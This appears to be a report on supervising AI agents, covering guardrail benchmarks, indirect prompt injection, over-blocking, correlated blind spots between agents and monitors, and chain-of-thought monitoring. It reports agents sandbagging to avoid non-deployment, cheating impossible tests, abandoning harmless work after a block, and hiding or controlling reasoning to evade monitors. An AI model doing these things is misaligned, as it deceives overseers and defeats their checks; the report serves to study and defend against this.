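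ProbGuard, which predicts danger from earlier runs, shows the possible downsides of making agents safer much more clearly. Its household tests used tasks from the same benchmark as AgentSpec's. A higher threshold makes the supervisor step in sooner.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 0% |
| Stop the run | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 21.9% |
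| Stop the run | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 37.5% |
| Stop the run | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 74.5% |
| Stop the run | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 87.0% |
| Prompt the agent again | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 38.2% |

The last column assumes that no run was both unsafe and complete, which seems to have been true without a supervisor. At the strictest threshold, stopping runs cut the number of unsafe ones by 94%, but 87% of runs achieved nothing. Stopping 87% of runs at random would have reduced unsafe runs to about 5.3% and completed tasks to about 7.7%. The predictions therefore helped, but most of the reduction came from stopping so many runs.

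Prompting the agent again worked much better. With this method, 14% of runs were unsafe, 48% were complete, and about 38% were neither. Stopping the same share of runs at random would have left 25% unsafe and 37% complete.

The monitor probably matched its tests even more closely than AgentSpec did, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each task from 30 recorded runs. Their formal guarantee would require far more runs, between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks. In the driving tests, the threshold with no false alarms gave only 0.01 seconds of warning in one scenario, and the strictest threshold raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

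*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) takes its rules from policy documents instead of starting from a list of hazards. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract rules from regulations and company handbooks and translate them into logic. When an agent proposes an action, the monitor looks up the rules for that type of action and gathers the facts they depend on. It then calculates a safety score, giving the rules different weights because some of the extracted rules may be wrong. The action may go ahead if its score is high enough compared with the score for doing nothing.

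On recorded runs of a web agent, the monitor was correct about 91% of the time and had a false alarm rate of 4.8%. The researchers created the unsafe runs by attacking the agent so that it would break at least one of the policies their system had extracted. The test therefore doesn't cover harms that no policy mentions.

Chen, Kang and Li also let the monitor give the agent feedback while it worked on six websites. Among tasks that the agent completed, the average share that complied with policy rose from 45% to 64%. But this figure leaves out failed tasks, and they don't report beside it how many tasks the agent completed. For example, an unsupervised agent might complete 60 tasks, 30 of them within policy. If a supervisor made 20 of the non-compliant tasks and 10 of the compliant ones fail, compliance would rise from 50% to 67%, although the agent would do less legitimate work. The reported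 gain may be real, but readers can't tell from the published figure whether it came with this kind of loss.

### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An attacker who can't give the agent orders directly may put them in an email or web page that the agent will read. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. For example, a message to the building firm could contain a line telling the assistant to forward the firm's customer list. Even if the agent tries to obey, a supervisor can block the action.

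*NetInjectBench* (2026) tested defences for agents that manage computer networks. Without a defence, the agents chose an unsafe action in 82.5% of attacks. Various safety instructions to the model reduced this to between 18% and 26%. A second model acting as judge reduced it to 10%, and a fixed list of permitted actions to 5%. The paper cautions that the 5% must be read together with results on approved changes, since a fixed list may also block properly authorised changes. The paper's strictest defence, a gate that checks trusted records before a change, enforces the same boundary that the benchmark tests.

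*StepGuard* (2026) evaluates a trained monitor on several benchmarks. On AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office and banking tasks, the monitor cut the rate of successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, while the agent's score on its assigned tasks rose from 89.7% to 90.7%. On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell only from 21.2% to 9.3%, and the task score dropped from 73.3% to 66.7%. Because a trained monitor has no written rules to compare with the test cases, results on different benchmarks are the best evidence of how well it generalises. Another monitor in the same study, TS-Guard, cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 6.2% but judged only 56 of 100 independent, human-checked runs correctly.

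A defence in *LivePI* (2026) stopped every attack in its test. On 123 ordinary tasks, it sent 8 of 899 tool calls for review and blocked one. These figures are very low, but the researchers were testing their own defence. They had adapted its rules to sensitive resources such as cryptocurrency wallets, which were also among the targets in the test. The ordinary tasks may have involved such resources less often than a real user's work would.

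Supervision can block unauthorised calls without reducing the number of tasks an agent completes. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested fixed policies and other defences on two small models. The smaller model made unauthorised calls in 40% of cases even without an attacker prompting it. One version of the supervisor blocked these calls and raised the completion of harmless tasks by 21 percentage points. A version with more layers let through no violations, but may have lowered completion slightly, from 50% to 44%. With the larger model, the layered version again let through no violations, and the agent completed nearly all its harmless tasks with or without it. The tests used attacks fixed in advance, so they don't show whether the supervisor would stop an attacker who adapts to it.

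Scoring errors can be larger than the differences between defences. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a scorer that counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, whatever it used the tool for, so an ordinary payment to the timber merchant could count as a theft. The scorer reported a success rate of 21.7% on runs where the true rate was 1.2%. Because of another fault, 91% of the planted instructions were removed before the agent could read them but were still counted as attacks, which would make almost any defence look effective. A third fault attributed ordinary software errors to the defence, which made it look too strict.

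### What blocking costs

Checking simple rules takes little computation, but elaborate reasoning takes considerably more. AgentSpec needs about three milliseconds to check the conditions for a coding agent whose average run takes 25 seconds. StepGuard's monitor takes about 0.6 seconds per tool call. ShieldAgent takes 31 to 34 seconds per case and sends about ten queries to GPT-4o. Giving GPT-4o the whole policy and asking for a verdict takes one query and about 6.5 seconds, but the verdict is right only about 75% of the time. A half-minute delay is acceptable when an agent is writing a letter but would be far too long during a phone call.

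Over-blocking is usually a bigger drawback than the check itself, partly because agents respond badly to refusals. *AgentGuard* (2026) reports 300 supervised runs of a coding agent on 100 tasks. In 55 of them, the agent left harmless work unfinished, even though it could have done that work without the blocked action. The paper identifies agents giving up after a block as the main remaining problem. At the building firm, an assistant blocked from paying one suspicious invoice would also fail to pay the honest suppliers in the same inbox.

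The most cautious monitor can therefore be the least useful. StepGuard's comparison includes ShieldAgent-THU, which appears to be unrelated to the system by Chen, Kang and Li. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests with harmless counterparts, ShieldAgent-THU lowered the agent's score for harmful behaviour from 22.8 to 1.3, the best result in the study, but also lowered its completion score from 70.9 to 18.7. With StepGuard's own monitor, the harm score was somewhat higher, at 3.4, but the completion score was 52.8.

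Some losses don't appear in a completion score. Fo's privacy guardrail removed something the user had asked to share, such as travel dates or a property address, from most of the messages it changed. These removals didn't change any grades, but they sometimes left the recipient without necessary information. Once an outsider had joined an email thread, the guardrails also kept Fo from accessing the user's task list from that thread, so Fo couldn't record a supplier's reply in the list.

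How much over-blocking matters depends on what share of requests are real traps. Suppose one in ten ambiguous requests is a trap and the rest resemble Wajo's controls. Among 1,000 such requests, Fo's guardrails would reduce violations from about 12 to 6 but increase the number of legitimate requests handled wrongly from about 61 to 79, or roughly three extra mistakes for each violation avoided. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the guardrails could still be worthwhile if a violation means leaking a diagnosis and a mistake means asking an unnecessary question.

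### Evidence from real use

A limited search of research papers found no before-and-after study and no randomised trial of a supervisor's effect on harm in real use. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a system in production, but its counts of correct and mistaken blocks come from a benchmark. Anthropic's comparison of auto mode with human approval used planted commands, so it doesn't measure harm in real use either. Olieslagers and colleagues acknowledge they did not measure how often Fo's real users experience violations.

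Nobody can convert a benchmark result into a number of harms prevented without knowing how often real errands contain traps like Wajo's. Fo's guardrails would prevent about six violations in 10,000 errands if one errand in a hundred contains such a trap, but only about six in a million if one in 10,000 does.

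## What happens when the agent and its supervisor share the same weaknesses?

A situation that confuses an agent will often confuse its monitor too, and then more errors get through. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its actions wrong and its monitor misses 10% of errors in general. Multiplying the two figures gives an undetected error in 0.1% of actions, but the actual rate will be higher if the monitor is worse at catching this agent's errors than at catching errors in general.

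### Why multiplying usually gives the wrong answer

Suppose, with invented figures, that the building firm's assistant handles 10,000 payments and letters, and 5% of them are hard. A hard case might be an invoice that covers two orders and subtracts a credit from a third. The assistant gets 16% of the hard cases wrong, and the monitor would miss 80% of those errors. The assistant gets 0.2% of the other cases wrong, and the monitor would miss 6% of those errors.

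| | Cases | Errors | Errors the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 500 | 80 | 64 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 19 | about 1 |
| All | 10,000 | 99 | about 65 |

Averaged over all the cases, the assistant's error rate is 0.99% and the monitor's miss rate is 9.7%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.096%, or about 10 undetected errors. The true rate is about 0.65%, or 65 errors, nearly seven times as high.

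The multiplication fails because four-fifths of the assistant's errors occur in the cases where the monitor is weakest. The monitor catches only about 34% of the errors the assistant actually makes, but a tester who planted errors evenly across the firm's work would measure a detection rate of about 90%.

The correct formula has an extra term:

undetected error rate = average error rate × average miss rate + covariance

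The covariance measures how much the two rates rise and fall together across situations. Here it is about 0.555 percentage points, much more than the 0.096 from the multiplication. It would be zero if the monitor did equally well in hard and ordinary cases, and negative if the monitor did best where the assistant does worst, in which case fewer errors would get through than the multiplication gives.

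The result also depends on how common hard cases are. If their share rose from 5% to 10%, undetected errors would roughly double to 1.3%, even if the assistant and monitor stayed the same. A fraudster could cause such a rise by deliberately sending confusing invoices.

### Programs written separately

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago, when they tried to make programs more reliable by writing several versions of each. In N-version programming, separate teams write a program to the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the idea dates from 1978, and cost was a major obstacle to it. Language models have now made extra versions cheap, and people have begun experimenting with the technique again.

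The method's promise rested on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is unlikely. They imagined all the programmers who might have written a version, and defined θ(*x*) as the share of them whose program would fail on the input *x*. If two versions come from programmers picked at random, the probability that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

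P(both fail) = *p*² + σ²

Here *p* is the average failure rate of a single version, and σ² is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. The versions fail independently only if σ² is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard. If difficulty varies, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs even when the programmers work separately.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails in one condition and a 60% chance in another. If the condition is chosen at random, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if the coins were independent.

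The gap is small for coins but can be very large when failures are rare. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, every programmer's version handles the same 99% or so of inputs correctly, and no input causes more than one version in ten to fail. The average version fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on about four inputs in 100 million. In the example, they do so on about six in a million, roughly 145 times as often. A majority vote among five versions reduces failures by a factor of about 100, but would reduce them by a factor of more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Eckhardt and Lee had to make up the distribution of difficulty because there were almost no data.

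*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million further tests and compared the results with those of a reference program.

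Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. In two tests, eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, but the evidence was far stronger than that level suggests, because the result was about 100 standard deviations from what would be expected under independence.

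The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all appeared in programs from both universities, so similar training at one university doesn't explain the result. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two different ways. In a questionnaire, the students also named much the same parts of the problem as the hardest.

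About half of the faults affected two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and testing may remove the slips that only one programmer makes but leave the misconceptions that many share. If the same is true of AI agents, testing an agent before release could make it more reliable but leave the errors that a similar monitor is most likely to miss.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* stresses that the experiment examined only whether versions fail independently, and that the researchers never claimed the method doesn't work at all. But nobody can simply assume independence for a system where lives are at stake, and *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*,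 by Butler and Finelli, argues that experiments can't establish it either at the reliability such systems need. By the rule of three, showing that two versions fail together less than once in a billion runs would take three billion runs without a joint failure.

### Language models make similar mistakes

Two language models may well have more in common than two students, since developers train them on much of the same public text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong:

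| | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

A monitor that works out its own answer and compares it with the agent's will raise an alarm when the two differ, even if both are wrong. But if it makes the same mistake as the agent, it takes the matching answers as confirmation.

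Buying the monitor from another company may help less than hoped. On the Helm data, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added about 7 points, a shared architecture about 8, and the same higher accuracy in both models about 5. A firm that wants both a capable agent and a capable monitor will therefore probably get two models that share many errors, even if different companies make them.

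The figures may exaggerate the problem. Random choice is a low baseline for agreement, because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make models look less independent, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and both be marked wrong. That could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors, though probably not all of the similarity between models.

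Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. A score of 0 means they agree no more often than that. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to each answer, but two monitors that each label letters "acceptable" or "not acceptable" can illustrate the basic calculation. If each is right 90% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are right on 81% of letters and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If they instead agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above the expected agreement, out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of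 letters instead of 1%, so even a middling score means a large increase in shared errors.

Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge written answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation could reflect quality, because better models are also more similar to good judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model correct on 71% of questions and a Llama model correct on 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions (51% against 41%).

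They also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. If it continues, monitors will share more errors with agents just as people come to rely on monitors for work they can't easily check themselves.

Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models released before 2025, and neither tested a monitor that watches an agent's actions. Checking an action can also be easier than choosing it. A model that would never have thought to look for a duplicate invoice may still recognise one when asked. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also acknowledge that similarity was correlated with higher marks but wasn't shown to cause them. The studies make shared blind spots likely, but they can't provide the covariance for any particular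 agent and monitor.

### Models that review their own actions

An agent and its supervisor are most closely related when the agent monitors itself, as when a coding agent reviews code it has just written. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that models rated an action as safer and more correct when it was presented as their own than when the same action was presented without saying who took it.

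The bias was strongest for actions the model had just generated, and weaker for actions by people or other models that the researchers presented as its own. This suggests that the model partly recognises its own work, so hiding the label may not remove the whole effect. A developer who tests a self-monitor on transcripts from another source will also see less of the bias than users will, and may set the alarm threshold too high.

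A separate model call that sees only the proposed action should avoid some of a model's bias towards its own work. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way, because its classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose. But the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, so they may still misunderstand the same situations, and separating the calls doesn't address that.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. The correlation between models' errors was an estimated 0.021 higher for pairs from the same company than for other pairs, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% interval from just below zero to about 0.045). With only 20 models, the result is compatible with no effect or a modest one.

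Shared errors don't always favour the agent, either. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models but understated the accuracy of stronger ones. Whenever its own answer was wrong, it marked the stronger models' correct answers as errors. A monitor weaker than its agent could therefore raise false alarms in the same hard cases where it misses real errors.

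### Four kinds of independence

People who call a supervisor independent may mean that it makes different errors from the agent, has different information, has separate technical access, or belongs to someone with different interests. The building firm could have any one of these without the others.

Suppose the firm buys its monitor from another AI company, and the two models make different mistakes. A fraudster sends an invoice with a genuine order number, the right price and a false account number. If the monitor sees only the invoice that the assistant saw, it will probably approve the payment too, because nothing in the invoice shows that the account is false.

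Giving the monitor different information can help even if it runs on the same model as the assistant. For example, it can catch the fraud by looking up the account number in the firm's supplier records. But when the owner says "pay whatever is due", the monitor may misunderstand her in the same way as the assistant and approve a bill that she is disputing.

*Separate technical access* means that the assistant can't change the supervisor, the records it relies on, or what happens to its alarms. Suppose the assistant also keeps the supplier records up to date. It reads the fraudster's message about a new account, updates the record as part of its normal work, and then proposes the payment. The monitor checks the record and finds that the numbers match, but only because the assistant copied the fraudster's number into it. The record is therefore no longer an independent source of information.

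*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an aircraft incident that involved a similar dependence. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system rated healthier was in control, but a fault prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The alarm therefore depended on an assessment of the computers it was supposed to back up. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

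If one company sells both the assistant and the supervisor, and advertises how rarely its product interrupts people, it has a reason to keep alarms rare. Wajo, for example, wrote both Fo's guardrails and the traps that tested them. Such a company may still do honest and careful work, but its customers can't rule out that its interests influenced the alarm threshold, which is one argument for outside audits. A supervisor from an outside company would avoid this conflict of interest, but it could miss the same errors as the assistant if both used the same model.

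The owner can check the permission settings to see whether the assistant can edit the supplier records, and the contract to see who sells what. It is much harder to find out whether the monitor makes different errors from the assistant, because she has to test it on errors the assistant really makes.

### A checker simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a special case in which multiplying probabilities is valid. Their work grew out of the safety assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor on its own. One runs on about 100,000 lines of software, and the other is hard-wired and much simpler. Nobody could plausibly claim that the software had no faults, but an engineer might claim this about the simpler system and estimate the probability of being wrong.

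Let *p*A be the probability that the complex system fails when the reactor needs to shut down. Let *p*B be the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that it has some design fault that would make it fail in at least one situation. Both systems can fail together only if the complex one fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple system fails every time the complex one does. Even so:

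P(both fail) ≤ *p*A × *p*B

This works because *p*B is the probability that the simple system contains a fault, not its failure rate. A monitor's miss rate can be 6% in ordinary cases and 80% in hard ones, but whether the simple system contains a fault doesn't change between emergencies, and if it has none, no emergency is hard for it. Learning that an emergency was hard for the complex system therefore doesn't make a fault in the simple one more likely.

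The people assessing the two systems don't know the exact probabilities, and their doubts about both may have a common source. For example, the designers may have misunderstood what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term, *C*, for causes of failure that affect both systems:

P(both fail) ≤ *C* + *P*A × *P*B

The capital letters represent the assessors' beliefs. With *C* at one in 100,000, *P*A at one in 1,000 and *P*B at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. Half of that is *C*, so improving the two systems could at most halve the bound. The paper develops a similar bound for aircraft, where a simple monitor watches a complex system and raises an alarm.

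The building firm could apply this reasoning to its rule against paying the same invoice number twice. Suppose the assistant tries to make a duplicate payment on one invoice in 1,000, and the firm is 99% sure that the rule has no fault that would ever let such a payment through. The bound is then one in 100,000, plus *C*. It would remain valid for a new assistant once the firm had substituted that assistant's error rate.

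But *C* may be the largest part. The merchant might send a reminder with a new reference number, or the assistant might misread the number and pass the wrong one to the rule. The rule would then work as its author intended, but the firm would still pay twice. The firm wants to avoid paying any debt twice, and a repeated invoice number is a good but imperfect sign that a debt has already been paid.

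A monitor whose designers had chosen the wrong indicator nearly had terrible consequences in May 1997, when an Airbus A300 operating as American Airlines Flight 903 went into a series of stalls. The onboard monitor treated a roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, because an airliner shouldn't roll that fast. The plane really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered an automatic reset, which blanked the pilots' main instrument displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified.

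The argument is much weaker for open-ended tasks. No exact rule covers the firm's letters, and a language model that reviews them will certainly miss some bad ones, so the probability that it is imperfect is 1. The bound then becomes *p*A × 1, which is the assistant's error rate. The reviewer may still catch many errors, but the argument no longer guarantees that it catches any.

A single observed miss disproves a claim of perfection. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues have since analysed a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. Even that weaker standard seems too high for a reviewer like the Claude Code classifier, which missed 17% of real overreach in Anthropic's test.

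Either system can also put the reactor into a safe state, whereas stopping the assistant halfway through the inbox may itself do harm. The bound covers only missed failures. Littlewood and Rushby analyse unnecessary interventions separately, and warn that if these are harmful, the monitor needs to be much less likely to cause them. This is another reason to use exact rules for payments, where a false alarm usually causes only a short delay.

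### What a partly correlated monitor is worth

A monitor doesn't have to be independent to be useful. In the example with 10,000 cases, the monitor reduced the errors that got through from 99 to 65. Littlewood and Rushby likewise argue that separately written programs can be considerably more reliable together than alone, even when dependence means their failure rates can't be multiplied. In Eckhardt and Lee's example, the improvement was a hundredfold, which was well worth having although it was far less than independence predicted.

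This is a good reason not to dismiss a monitor just because it is related to the agent, but it doesn't justify adding more and more similar monitors. Eckhardt and Lee show that majority voting can increase errors on inputs that most versions get wrong. If 60% of possible versions fail on an input, adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A firm can avoid this by blocking an action whenever any reviewer objects, since an extra reviewer then can't cause a miss. But each extra reviewer adds false alarms, and one with the same blind spots as the others catches few additional errors.

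Correlation should also affect which monitor the firm chooses. Suppose a second monitor misses 20% of errors in both hard and ordinary cases. Its average miss rate is about twice the first monitor's 9.7%, so it would look worse in a test that spread errors evenly over the firm's work. But it would miss only about 20 of the assistant's 99 errors, compared with 65 for the first monitor. If the two raise equally many false alarms, the firm should choose the second.

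The greater danger is that the owner relies on the multiplied figure. If she expects 10 undetected errors and there are 65, she may stop checking payments that she would otherwise have read. She could test the figure by carefully checking 1,000 randomly chosen cases that the monitor approved. If the figure were right, there would be about one error among them, but the true rate would produce six or seven, which is usually enough to tell the difference. But most of the errors will be in the complicated invoices, which she may also find hard.

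## What can a supervisor fail to see?

A supervisor can only judge what reaches it. If the building firm's assistant makes a payment that bypasses the supervisor, the firm gets no protection, however accurate the supervisor is and however different it is from the assistant. Even a supervisor that receives every tool call may fail to recognise harm or learn of it too late.

### Gaps in coverage

Suppose the firm's supervisor checks every call the assistant makes to the bank and the mailbox. The owner later connects the assistant to her accounting program, which can also schedule transfers, but forgets to add a check for it. A payment scheduled there goes to the bank overnight unchecked, even though nobody attacked the supervisor.

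AI developers have had similar gaps in their own monitoring. In March 2026, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), he found that a bug had kept the monitor from reviewing calls to subagents, the helpers that an agent starts for part of a task. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later tested OpenAI's system and found that about 10% of the internal coding traffic it was supposed to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. OpenAI had reported a share of under 0.1% in March, so a company can't measure coverage once and then rely on the result.

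A supervisor can also read everything and still miss a kind of harm it wasn't told to look for. The firm has rules for duplicate invoices and new accounts, and its reviewer looks for leaked prices and contracts. A customer complains of damp, and the assistant replies with a kind apology that accepts the blame for a leaking roof. The letter contains nothing confidential, but the firm could lose its insurance cover because of it. An instruction to flag anything that could harm the firm would apply to this letter, but the reviewer would still have to work out that an apology can affect insurance.

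Some harm comes from several actions that are each acceptable. On Thursday morning, the assistant pays nine bills. Each is due and goes to the right account, but together they leave too little in the bank for Friday's wages. LeBet's method of adding up suspicious steps wouldn't help, because none of the nine payments is suspicious. The supervisor would need to know the bank balance and the wage bill, and check whether the balance covers the wages plus all nine payments.

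Supervision is harder when several agents share the work. Suppose a second assistant books deliveries and writes "timber approved, pay on arrival" in a shared calendar, meaning that the foreman has approved the wood's quality. The payments assistant takes this to mean the owner has approved payment, and pays a bill she is disputing. If each assistant has its own supervisor, one supervisor sees a harmless calendar entry and the other sees a payment that appears to be approved.

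Even in a single run, the actions may not show why the assistant took them. If it quotes a customer £9,200 for an extension, the price could come from the firm's price list or from a guess, and the letter would look the same. The assistant's written reasoning might show where the price came from, unless the developer hides it or it contains only "Now I'll reply to the customer".

Finally, a supervisor's judgment can be correct but too late. A nightly review might identify a payment that went to a fraudster that morning, but the money would already be gone.

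The owner can close some of these gaps with ordinary care, such as listing every tool the assistant can use and checking the balance before each batch of payments. But she can't write rules for harms she hasn't thought of. That is one reason developers rely heavily on the agent's reasoning, which may reveal a problem that no rule describes.

### What visible reasoning adds

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The most useful evidence is often the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts.

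Researchers at OpenAI measured how much this reasoning contributes. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, needed cases in which they already knew the right verdict, and they constructed these in three ways:

- In intervention tests, they changed something in the agent's instructions and checked whether its behaviour changed. For example, they told a model that it would not be deployed if it showed advanced knowledge of cybersecurity. The monitor had to find evidence that this had influenced the answer. One model wrote, "So choose C to be wrong."
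- In process tests, they set problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires a particular theorem. When the model got the right answer, the monitor had to find the method in its reasoning.
- In outcome tests, they set tasks whose result reveals what the agent did. If a programming task is impossible but the agent's code passes the tests, the agent must have cheated, and the monitor had to recognise this.

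They scored each monitor with one number:

score = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Unlike precision, the score doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so researchers can use it to compare models. But it weighs missed bad actions and false alarms equally. A monitor that catches 90% of bad actions without false alarms scores 0.9, and so does one that catches all of them but flags 10% of the good ones. At the building firm, the second monitor would interrupt one honest payment in ten. Guan and colleagues note that their monitors often had very few false alarms, in which case the score mostly reflects the share of bad actions caught.

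Their usual monitor, GPT-5 Thinking, did only moderately well when it received just the agents' actions and final answers. It did much better with the reasoning alone, and generally did best with all three. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor, so a developer can sometimes get similar ability and better monitoring by replacing a large model with a smaller one that reasons for longer, although this uses more computation. In preliminary tests, asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies also improved monitoring.

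The monitor generally did poorly when it received only actions or short reasoning, and Guan and colleagues doubt that developers could rely on it for safety in such cases. This may often apply to the building firm's assistant, because paying an ordinary bill doesn't require much reasoning.

Showing the monitor more reasoning doesn't always help, however. Anthropic's auto mode classifier doesn't receive the agent's prose, and an AISI simulation suggests that this precaution can make a large difference. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of the runs in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain, because OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of runs or explain the result, and two models from one family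 may share blind spots.

These findings are compatible because an agent's reasoning helps a monitor if it reveals what the agent is doing, but can hurt if it offers a plausible excuse. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it, and hold the action if either flags it. In the AISI simulation, such a pair would have missed at most 19% of the violations, but it would also have raised every false alarm from either monitor.

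Reasoning can also leave out what influenced the agent. In an Anthropic experiment from April 2025, which Exame also describes, researchers gave models hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, but the building firm would have the same problem if its assistant quoted a price from an old email and then justified it by the size of the job.

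### Why reasoning may become less useful

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, AISI and other organisations wrote in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading a model's reasoning was a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile safety method. Developers don't design models mainly to be easy to monitor, so a change they make for another reason could make the models' reasoning less informative.

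AISI's report *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor and colleagues, May 2026), based partly on interviews with 25 experts, identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. For example, future models might store memories or exchange messages in a form that people can't read. Monitoring actions alone would still provide some protection, but mainly for tasks in which harmful actions are easy to recognize. Methods that examine a model's internal activity could help, but the more advanced ones are not yet ready for wide use in safety-critical work. The experts disagreed on several points, including whether models that reason without readable text will become standard.

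The better a model can control what it writes in its reasoning, the more easily it could hide a plan from a monitor that reads that reasoning. In early tests, models had little of this control. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking followed instructions about its own reasoning only 0.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. An earlier model told to avoid the word "XOR" used it, noticed the mistake, and then used it four more times.

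OpenAI's September report on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was much less encouraging. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives the figures for reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens:

| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The 0.3% figure for GPT-5.4 comes from longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so it doesn't belong in this table. When researchers told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less.

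The tests show what Astra can do when told to hide its reasoning, not whether it would do so on its own initiative. Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The lower count could mean that Astra behaves better or that it is harder to monitor.

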